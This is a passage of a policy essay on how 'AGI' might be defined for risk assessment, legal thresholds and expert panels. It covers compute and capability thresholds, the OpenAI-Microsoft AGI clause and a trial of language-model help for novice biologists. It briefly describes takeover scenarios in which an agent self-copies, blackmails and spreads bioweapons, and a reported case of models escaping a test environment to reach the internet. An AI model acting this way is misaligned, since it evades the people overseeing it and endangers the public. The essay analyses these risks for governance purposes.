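Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt later helped to write the ten-domain definition of AGI, but that paper names the dangers separately. Besides Recursive AI and Replacement AI, it defines "Pandemic AI", "Cyberwarfare AI" and "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Together with Replacement AI, these three match the four harms quite closely. Even terms this specific need care. A Pandemic AI must be able to "engineer and produce" a new pathogen, so a strict reading excludes a system that only coaches a person through the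 work, which is the case biosecurity specialists usually assess.

Bengio and colleagues instead call their subject "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can perform a variety of tasks, and reserve "AGI" for a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The distinction goes back to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which describes general-purpose AI as "a much weaker concept" than AGI. The 2025 edition explains that AGI has no universal definition, whereas several existing systems count as general-purpose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explicitly follows this wording.

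"General-purpose AI" is not much more precise than "AGI". Morris and colleagues list AlphaFold as a narrow system, but Bengio and colleagues count its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to many tasks in biology. The vagueness causes fewer problems in Bengio and colleagues' review because the term only defines the review's scope. Qualifying as general-purpose does not make a system dangerous or safe, and the reviewers assess each harm with its own evidence.

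### A question that an experiment could answer

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial with 153 novices whose results virologists and superforecasters had tried to predict. The trial tested whether language models help beginners with hands-on laboratory work, a question that specifies the user, the kind of help and one stage of the path to harm.

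The researchers randomly chose which participants could use language models as well as the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, so they could not pick the most favorable result afterwards.

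Language models did not help more people complete the core sequence of tasks, but the other results were slightly more favourable to AI. The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% in the other group), although the differences could be due to chance. Its members also tended to get further before they got stuck. After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model using all five tasks and estimated that language models multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35.

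Assessors can put a number like this into a threat model. In the invented example of a novice who wants to make a virus, only the 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory changes. The chance of getting through the planning, the materials and the laboratory work rises from 2.25% to about 3%. Using the ends of the range gives 1.6% and 5.3%. The estimate is still very uncertain, but assessors know which measurement would make it less so.

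The trial also suggested why strong test scores had not led to successful laboratory work. The models often gave wrong recommendations in one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because videos can demonstrate manual techniques.

The work needed expertise from several fields. Specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design and approved publication after considering whether it would be dangerous. An independent statistician did the randomisation. Two of the funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, each had a representative among the advisers, but Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

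The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it is a baseline and not evidence that current models are safe. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete the core sequence. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. But another team could repeat it with newer models and more people and compare the results directly, because the question would be the same.

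### What a list of capabilities leaves out

A list of dangers can't include ones nobody has thought of, and it may also omit ones its authors know about. In one scenario in *Superintelligence Strategy*, companies and armies hand over one decision after another to AI because their competitors do, until they depend on it too heavily to switch it off. This requires none of the three capabilities that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang tell policymakers to watch. Competent office and military systems that everyone relies on could be enough.

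Abilities can also be more dangerous in combination. In another of the paper's scenarios, a deliberately released AI agent steals money, copies itself to other data centres, blackmails its opponents, takes over robots and uses them to spread biological weapons. Specialists who each tested one of these abilities might find nothing alarming, particularly if a person would normally have to connect the steps.

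Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, including deception, persuasion and the ability to evade oversight, and expect that a system would need several at once. Experts do not agree on which combination would be sufficient. Seven capabilities allow 120 combinations of two or more, far too many to test thoroughly. Bengio and colleagues also find that too few researchers have worked out detailed threat models for loss of control, and that capabilities may interact in ways nobody understands well.

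People who talk about "general" intelligence often have in mind the flexibility to reach a goal in more than one way. A general system might find another route when a safeguard blocks the first, but a threat model with fixed steps describes only one. Replacing "AGI" with three or seven named capabilities could make assessors overlook the alternatives.

The label "AGI" may lead assessors to expect surprises, but it doesn't identify specific threats they can test for. Most definitions don't require the combination of broad ability and autonomy that causes the worry. For example, a system could match skilled adults on most tasks and still wait for a person's instructions after each one.

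Engineers in other fields have methods for finding dangers that no one has identified yet. Probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme, estimates how likely different chains of events are and how much harm each would do. In a nuclear power plant, for instance, engineers use it to find sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and to decide where an extra safeguard would help most.

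*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that starts with a broad classification of what a system can do, what it knows and what its surroundings allow. Assessors use this classification to search systematically for hazards, including some that are not commonly discussed. They then trace possible paths from the system's features to harm in society, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They compare these paths with test results and record the assumptions behind each risk estimate.

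Because AI has little history of disasters, assessors use broad ranges instead of exact probabilities. For example, they might put a hypothetical accident's annual probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and its death toll between 1,000 and 10,000. The expected toll would then be between 1 and 100 deaths per year. Even this wide range may be enough to show that the accident deserves more attention than one with an expected toll of 0.01 deaths per year.

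The method is weaker when applied to AI. Engineers can calculate the risk of a power cut from the failure rates of transformers and circuit breakers, but nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. AI systems can also fail in ways that no diagram includes. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The estimates therefore depend heavily on judgement, and the main advantage is that other experts can see and challenge the assumptions. The researchers recommend leaving a generous margin in the estimate for dangers that nobody can foresee, which a threat model can include without mentioning AGI.

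Some protections also work when nobody foresaw the cause. Bengio and colleagues give the example of offline backups, which let an organisation rebuild its computers after an attack. They help whether the attacker was a criminal with a chatbot or an AI acting alone, and whichever weakness the attack exploited.

Measures of autonomy and task length address the problem of combined abilities more directly. To finish a long software project alone, a system has to plan, track its progress, and notice and recover from mistakes, so one result reflects many abilities working together. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is still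 far away.

Task length is also an incomplete measure of risk. The best-known measurements use software tasks, so a system that can program alone for a week may still be no help in a laboratory. A long task can also be harmless, and its length doesn't show what a system tends to do or what its owners allow it to do. For job loss, Sarma and colleagues prefer to monitor the labour market directly, because workforce policy can respond to displacement as it appears, whereas security measures need to follow changes in capability.

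A biosecurity specialist could use task length alongside a virology test. A system that gives expert answers but loses track of a task after ten minutes can still advise a person who does the work, so the specialist would examine who may ask it questions. If the system could also pursue a project for two weeks without supervision, she would need to know which laboratories and suppliers it could contact on its own.

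## Which definitions can carry a legal or policy threshold?

A law or contract has to state in advance what will trigger a duty, whereas a biosecurity specialist can weigh several measurements and revise her judgment later. The trigger is a threshold, a stated level of some measured quantity. People must be able to detect a crossing early enough to act, and companies should not be able to avoid the threshold through trivial changes. Systems past it should be more dangerous than others, at least on average. A named person or body has to decide whether a system has crossed the threshold.

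Choosing who judges whether a system meets the definition also means choosing who holds power. Aguilera Briones calls a public institution's ability to contest, certify and revise a definition it adopted from elsewhere "definitional sovereignty". A government that copied the wording of OpenAI's charter into a statute would be adopting a standard written by a company it meant to regulate, and would need its own experts to apply it.

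### A sharp line for a vague idea

A vague term can still have a clear legal threshold. "Adult" is vague because people mature gradually, but many countries grant full legal rights at 18. Age stands in for maturity because officials can check it on a document, few people can fake it, and older teenagers usually have better judgement than younger ones. Some sensible 17-year-olds aremisclassified as a result, as are some reckless 19-year-olds. Legislators accept these errors because testing everyone's maturity would be slow, expensive and open to abuse. They can also set different ages for different purposes without a court having to decide which one makes someone an adult. In most of the United States, a person can drive at 16, vote at 18 and buy alcohol at 21.

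Lawmakers cannot treat AGI in the same way because they have no single quantity comparable to age. The term is ambiguous as well as vague. Its definitions refer to different quantities, such as paid work, learning speed and scores in ten mental domains, and a system can be high on one and low on another. Lawmakers would have to choose a meaning before they could settle the borderline cases by convention.

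### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI tried for years to use AGI as a contractual threshold. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through later announcements. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, which OpenAI's charter defined only loosely. At first, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

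In December 2024 The Information reported a more concrete test, based on documents OpenAI had distributed to investors. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This test was easier to apply than the charter's wording, but it still depended on the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone would have had to forecast sales to judge whether it was met.

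On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that, under the next version of the agreement, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified one. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032, even for models built after AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power.

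The panel solved only part of the problem, because OpenAI still had to declare AGI before the panel could verify anything, and the announcement did not include the definition, the panel members' names or the standard of proof. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and process had not changed, but again did not say what they were.

The current terms between Microsoft and OpenAI date from 27 April 2026. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue as before through 2030, up to a total cap, and OpenAI (2026) describes these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and The Decoder also reports this. Greg Brockman likewise said in September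 that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract.

The companies had struggled to define the event, and eventually replaced it with two dates and a sum of money. This suits a commercial contract, where both sides want to know what they will owe. A safety law can't rely on dates in the same way, because a dangerous capability may arrive before or after any date the legislature picks.

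### Counting computing power

The main laws on advanced AI avoid the word "AGI" and start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed a similar starting point for US federal law.

| Rule | Training compute | Company size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | No minimum | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents |
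| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 | Above $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Test for four named risks, publish the results, engage an outside evaluator |

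California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI.

In the EU, crossing the compute threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the figure. California's lawmakers left less room for adjustment. An early California State Assembly analysis describes a provision letting the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" as the technology advanced. A later Assembly analysis reports that, to meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed that power, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. Such bargaining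 was common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

A developer can estimate before a large training run whether it will cross a compute threshold, because it plans the run in advance and knows roughly how many operations it will take. A court could also check that number against company records far more easily than it could decide what "most" work means. But compute is only weakly linked to harm, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing power.

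On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Such models are not "frontier models" under California's law, whatever they can do. The law still applies to Anthropic if it has trained even one larger model, but it requires a transparency report only for each new frontier model. The law would not apply at all to a company that had trained only models below the threshold.

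backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov adds that the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which nobody has established.

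A fixed compute threshold can quickly become outdated. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods let developers reach the same ability each year with a third of the previous year's compute. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 / 3^t after t years, or about 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and a few weeks later it would fall below the European threshold of 10^25 too. Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover more and more harmless models from small developers, which is one reason to add a revenue test.

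Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the count only decides who has to test and report, and that the tests are then a direct check for danger. This works if few dangerous models fall below the threshold, because nobody has to test those models. Anthropic partly recognises this problem in its framework. It would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, and it suggests that a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Its proposed compute threshold is also a tenth of California's, which looks wiser after Kaplan's disclosure.

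Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who suggested in November 2026 that companies set limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss indicates how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and a lower loss is better. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss reflects better methods as well as bigger computers, so it avoids the main weakness of compute. But it doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make its model much more capable without crossing the limit.

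### Naming the dangerous capability

Companies' own safety frameworks tie thresholds more closely to harm by naming in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. One example, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

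Anthropic has one threshold for existing chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. Two months later, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

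The distinction is useful because the two capabilities call for different precautions. Help with a known weapon could increase the number of people able to carry out an attack, while help with a novel weapon would matter more for skilled teams, whose work might defeat existing vaccines and detectors. A developer can add safeguards at the lower threshold and keep stronger ones for the higher threshold, whereas a single threshold at "AGI" would group both capabilities with the ability to do office work.

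Each threshold still has borderline cases, so someone has to decide how much help is enough and whether a modified version of a known virus counts as novel. A fixed test score could settle this by convention, as a birthday does for adulthood, but the test would have to be chosen carefully. In the trial with 153 novices, models that did well on written questions did not reliably help participants in the laboratory. Anthropic has sometimes acted without proof that a model had reached a threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out.

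Capability thresholds can only be as good as the tests behind them. In a call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a federal framework proposed by OpenAI details how federal rules would override state laws but leaves the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors largely unspecified.

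Under the company frameworks, the developer also judges its own model. An outside assessor could address this, but a recent attempt shows that outside assessment can be difficult. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasoning behind those conclusions. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

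Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would receive unredacted reports and state publicly whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic also suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient.

California may soon need assessments of this kind. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for mandatory state standards, independent testing at every stage of development and emergency shutdown orders. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor "without human input". Read literally, that phrase would let a company avoid the cap by having one employee approve each design. A workable rule would need a measurable quantity, such as the share of research decisions that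 people still make, and someone with access to company records to judge compliance.

A ballot measure proposed in California in January 2026 would instead create an AI Safety Commission and let it define the capability threshold, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). This would allow the law to adapt to new evidence, but companies would not know what it required until the commission had defined the threshold.

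### Access before release in the United States

The federal government relies even more on officials' judgement. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to engage with the government before releasing their most advanced models (FGS Global, 2026). The government can have access to the models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

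Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

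Officials who decide case by case can respond to dangers that legislators didn't foresee, and a company cannot design a model to fall just short of a threshold it doesn't know. But developers can't tell in advance what will lead to a restriction, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat two similar models alike. Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, proposes limits on this discretion. A government agency could act only on listed violations, such as an inadequate evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and developers could challenge its decisions in an expedited court review.

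### How sure does a regulator need to be?

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI changes so quickly that early action can entrench ineffective rules, while delay can leave society exposed to serious risks. Decision theory offers a simple way to weigh the error of acting too early against the error of acting too late.

Let p be the probability that a system is past the danger point. C_false is the cost of acting when the system is not past it, and C_miss is the net loss from failing to act when it is. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of not acting is p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

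p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the regulator should act when p is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the regulator should act when p is above 10%. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and still reach different conclusions. One reason is that they weigh security risks differently against the benefits of innovation, so they need different levels of certainty.

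In a hypothetical case, a regulator must decide whether to require three more months of testing for a new model. The delay costs $1 billion whether or not the model is dangerous. If it is dangerous, the tests will prevent $20 billion of damage, so the net cost of not testing it (C_miss) is $20 billion minus the $1 billion delay cost, or $19 billion. The regulator should require the tests if the probability that the model is dangerous (p) is above 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. The law requires the regulator to treat AGI as the danger point but does not define it, and two advisers use different definitions.

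| What the experts estimate | Probability | Decision at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The model outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 30% | Require the tests |
| The model matches a well-educated adult in all ten mental domains | 2% | Allow the release |
| The model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus | 8% | Require the tests |

The advisers may agree completely about what the model can do, but their definitions lead to opposite decisions. If the danger is a virus, the regulator needs the 8% in the last row, and the ten-domain definition would let a risky model through. The economic definition happens to give the right answer here, but it could just as easily cause a needless delay. Suppose the specialists found that only one in ten models that meet the economic definition is dangerous, and that all other models are safe. The probability of danger would be 0.3 × 0.1,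 or 3%, which is too low to justify the cost of the tests.

The probability threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If the tests would prevent only half of the damage, C_miss falls to $9 billion and the regulator should act only above 10%, so an 8% probability is no longer enough. A cheap measure is justified at a much lower probability. A report that costs $1 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage from a dangerous model is worth requiring when p is only 0.1%. This supports requiring reports above a low compute line but demanding much stronger evidence before a ban. Estimating the inputs is the hardest part, because experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe and have little experience from which to calculate its cost.

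### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would keep AGI in regulation but define it by the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* calls this *autonomous* general intelligence. In the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he rejects "human level" as a standard because people differ greatly in their ability at any task and AI systems' abilities are uneven across tasks. He reserves "full" AGI for a system that can autonomously perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. He calls weaker general systems "expert-competitive" or "human-competitive", and acknowledges that all these categories are points on continuous scales.

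Aguirre proposes stricter duties for systems that are strong in more of the three properties. A system strong in none would face no special duties, while one strong in any two would need registration and independent safety audits. A system strong in all three would need approval before training and much firmer guarantees of safety before release. Aguirre would also prohibit models trained with more than 10^27 operations until governments agreed internationally to lift the cap.

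The combination suits the risk of losing control of a system that can pursue goals by itself, work in many areas and outwit the people supervising it. It also allows useful tools. A program that predicts protein structures can be extremely capable without being general or autonomous, and a general assistant can be safer if it waits for instructions.

Biological misuse fits the scheme less well. A model that only answers questions has little autonomy, but it might still help someone make a pathogen. Autonomy is also hard to determine at release, because a customer can connect the model to software that lets it plan and act for days. Regulators could test each model with the best agent software available, but they would then have to make three borderline judgements instead of one. The compute cap was meant to be a firmer limit, but Kaplan's disclosure weakens it. If models that advance the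 frontier need fewer than 10^26 operations, developers can use more than ten times that much compute before they reach the cap.

Aguirre's scheme could still be a reasonable rule for loss of control if separate thresholds covered biological and cyber capabilities. Unlike most definitions of AGI, it makes autonomy an explicit condition, so a regulator at least knows to test for it.

### Should policy drop the term?

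The simplest proposal is to stop using "AGI" in policy. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, welcomes the term's absence from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It calls the term arbitrary and irrelevant to the main questions about how a country should develop and use AI. It also argues that talk of imminent AGI alarms students, parents and teachers and brings AI labs more users, data and revenue.

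The EU, California and New York have all set legal thresholds without using the term "AGI". Regulators can also respond to dangerous events without it. When OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated testing environment and gained unauthorised access to the internet, nobody needed to decide whether the models were AGI before investigating.

Dropping the term "AGI" still leaves the difficulty of drawing a line. "Recursive self-improvement" and "systemic risk" have borderline cases too. California's "frontier model" is clear only because the law defines it with a numerical threshold. The law would have worked the same way if legislators had called these models "AGI", although many readers would have misunderstood it.

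The CNAS argument is weaker as a reason to ignore the possibility of AGI, because a loose term is good enough for long-range planning. A research agency can fund work on AGI's consequences without a precise definition, since no company loses a licence if scientists disagree about what qualifies.

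## How can experts from several fields agree on what they are assessing?

Scientists can study AGI's consequences without a precise definition, but before they jointly estimate a risk, they need to know they are all estimating the same thing. Suppose a government asks a biologist, an economist and an AI evaluator (someone who tests what models can do), "How likely is an AGI catastrophe by 2035?" They could spend the whole first meeting debating what "AGI" means, or they could give estimates for different events.

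One option is to put the definition aside and look for shared aims. RAND's *Framing the Challenge* says its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI does this by seeking common ground that "moves beyond definitional disagreements". *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity can benefit from AI only if people can live alongside it while keeping "meaningful agency", and if a security architecture keeps rival powers stable enough to make this possible. Fudan University's summary of the paper, which has the same title (2026), describes a debate between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat. Both camps could probably accept the two conditions, which may help them start talking about strategy. But a panel that agrees on aims still has to decide which event to estimate.

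### Bar the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers discusses arguments in which people agree on the relevant facts and differ only about language. The best-known example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. He goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

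Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to define the disputed word:

1. Stop using the word and its close synonyms.
2. Look for a statement in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute. Settling it either way should also settle the original dispute, or at least some of it.
3. If they find one, they have a real disagreement and can discuss that. If they find none, the dispute was probably verbal.

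In the hypothetical panel, the biologist puts the chance of an AGI catastrophe at 10% and the economist puts it at 1%. They then agree to avoid the terms "AGI", "human-level AI" and "catastrophe", which is just as unclear. The biologist explains that she was thinking of an epidemic started by an amateur with AI's help. The economist was thinking of cheap AI systems that put millions of office staff out of work. Neither had considered the other's scenario, so their estimates did not conflict. The evaluator then says that AI will be able to guide amateurs through difficult laboratory work by 2030, and the biologist doubts it. This disagreement does not depend on the terms they agreed to avoid, and experiments could help to settle it.

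When people dispute a question like "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing X with X₁ and X₂, one for each side's definition, and asking whether the sides still disagree about either. The panel could use AGI₁ for the system that guides amateurs and AGI₂ for the one that does office work. Ana and Ben, the hypothetical experts who shared every belief but defined AGI differently, would then have nothing left to disagree about.

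People can also agree on words while meaning different things, and this could happen with RAND's two conditions. A supporter of rapid development might think that people keep "meaningful agency" as long as they can choose between AI services, while an opponent might think that people must be able to switch the systems off. Having both state their views without the phrase would show whether they agree.

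Chalmers supports the method with examples rather than experiments, so it may not make panels faster or more accurate. It can also fail when a language has no other words for the point at issue. Chalmers expects this to happen rarely, mainly with very basic concepts such as moral ones. Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that people usually respond to a merely verbal dispute by declaring it over. This doesn't work when the word itself has consequences. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft could not have settled what they owed each other under their AGI clause by agreeing not to say "AGI".

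### Build a replacement for a stated purpose

The subscripts distinguish the two meanings, but "guides amateurs through laboratory work" is still vague. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing an unclear concept with a more exact one that suits a particular purpose. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* lists his four criteria, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be exact, similar enough to the old one to serve its intended uses, fruitful for research, and as simple as the other three criteria allow. It can still differ considerably from the old one. Whales counted as fish in everyday speech, but biologists reclassified them because the narrower concept was more useful for their work.

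Experts may need to replace one ambiguous word with several precise ones. For example, Carnap distinguished two senses in which evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. In the absolute sense, the evidence E makes the hypothesis H probable, so that P(H | E) is above some threshold. In the incremental sense, E only makes H more probable than before, so that P(H | E) > P(H). Suppose a test raises from 2% to 10% the probability that a model can guide an amateur through making a virus. The result confirms the danger incrementally, but not absolutely if the threshold is 50%. If the evaluator reports that the test "confirmed" the danger, a minister may well take this to mean that the danger is probable.

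Aguilera Briones applies explication to "AGI", asking what such a concept would have to do and which candidates could do it, instead of what the word really means. The panel can do the same on a smaller scale, specifying the people, tasks and conditions in each of its own terms:

- **Laboratory coach:** a publicly available AI system with which at least half of a group of untrained volunteers complete all three core tasks in a repeat of the trial with 153 novices. About 5% of the group with AI did so in the original.
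- **Cheap office worker:** a publicly available AI system that completes at least 80% of a fixed sample of remote office tasks, to the standard employers accept from staff and for no more than a tenth of the wage cost.

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that this kind of replacement changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise because ordinary language is imprecise. He thought that a problem that disappears when stated precisely was never a real one.

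Maher, who defends explication, considers Carnap's reply inadequate. It would be a poor reply to the minister, whose worry about "AGI" may include real dangers that neither new term covers. The panel can deal with Strawson's objection by keeping the original question on record and listing what the new terms leave out. Here they leave out AI agents that escape their owners' control, which the evaluator had in mind when the meeting began.

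### Write questions that events can settle

With the new terms, the minister's question becomes three:

| Expert | Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI evaluator | How likely is it that a laboratory coach will exist by the end of 2030? How likely is a cheap office worker? | A repeat of the laboratory trial, and a test on the fixed sample of tasks |
| Biologist | How likely is an epidemic caused by people that kills more than 100,000 between 2031 and 2035, if a laboratory coach exists by the end of 2030 and if none does? | Death counts and an investigation into the origin |
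| Economist | How likely is it that the share of American adults with a job will be at least ten percentage points lower in 2035 than in 2030, if a cheap office worker exists by the end of 2030 and if none does? | Official employment statistics |

The biologist no longer has to predict progress in AI, and the evaluator doesn't have to predict epidemics. The questions still have weak points. Investigators may argue for years about where an epidemic began. And only one of each pair of "if" questions will ever have an answer, because the laboratory coach either will or won't exist by the end of 2030.

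Several specialists from each field would give better estimates than one, if they combine their judgements carefully. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a method for doing this. Participants first clarify what each question means and privately give a best guess with a lower and an upper bound. They then see one another's answers, discuss the evidence and any differences in how they read the question, and privately estimate again. The organisers combine the second set of answers mathematically, so the participants don't have to reach a consensus.

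Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef and the number of days with water above 28 °C. They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, which worked remotely. When the monitoring data arrived, the researchers scored the estimates on three qualities:

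- **Accuracy:** how close the best guess was to the true value.
- **Informativeness:** how narrow the interval was.
- **Calibration:** how often the interval contained the true value. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives 80% intervals captures the truth in eight cases out of ten.

The groups' combined estimates almost always beat those of individuals. Discussion followed by a second estimate improved the judgements further and helped remove ambiguity from the questions. Removing ambiguity is especially useful for a panel from several fields, because its members may not notice that they read a question differently until they compare their numbers.

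Hemming and colleagues also review earlier research which found that, in many fields, experience, education and colleagues' recommendations did not predict who would make good estimates. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which describes using IDEA to forecast whether published findings would replicate, adds that more confident people are no more accurate on average. A varied group is therefore a safer choice than the most eminent specialist. Structured methods take time and money, so organisers often avoid them. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* recommends working remotely to reduce both.

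The reef study is weaker evidence that estimates about AI would be accurate, because its participants forecast quantities that scientists already monitored, and the results came in fairly soon. Nobody can yet score a forecast about AI in 2035. Discussion may also fail to resolve real disagreements, as happened in the 2022 forecasting tournament on extinction.

Suppose three biologists estimate the chance of the epidemic if a laboratory coach exists, and answer 1%, 5% and 6%. They discuss their answers and find that the first counted only deliberate releases, while the others included laboratory accidents. They add "deliberate or accidental" to the question and answer again, with 4%, 5% and 6%, which average 5%. Their average for a world without the coach is 2%. If the evaluators give the coach a 40% chance of existing, that possibility adds 0.4 × (5% − 2%), or 1.2 percentage points, to the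 risk of an epidemic. This assumes that the coach causes the whole difference between the two worlds.

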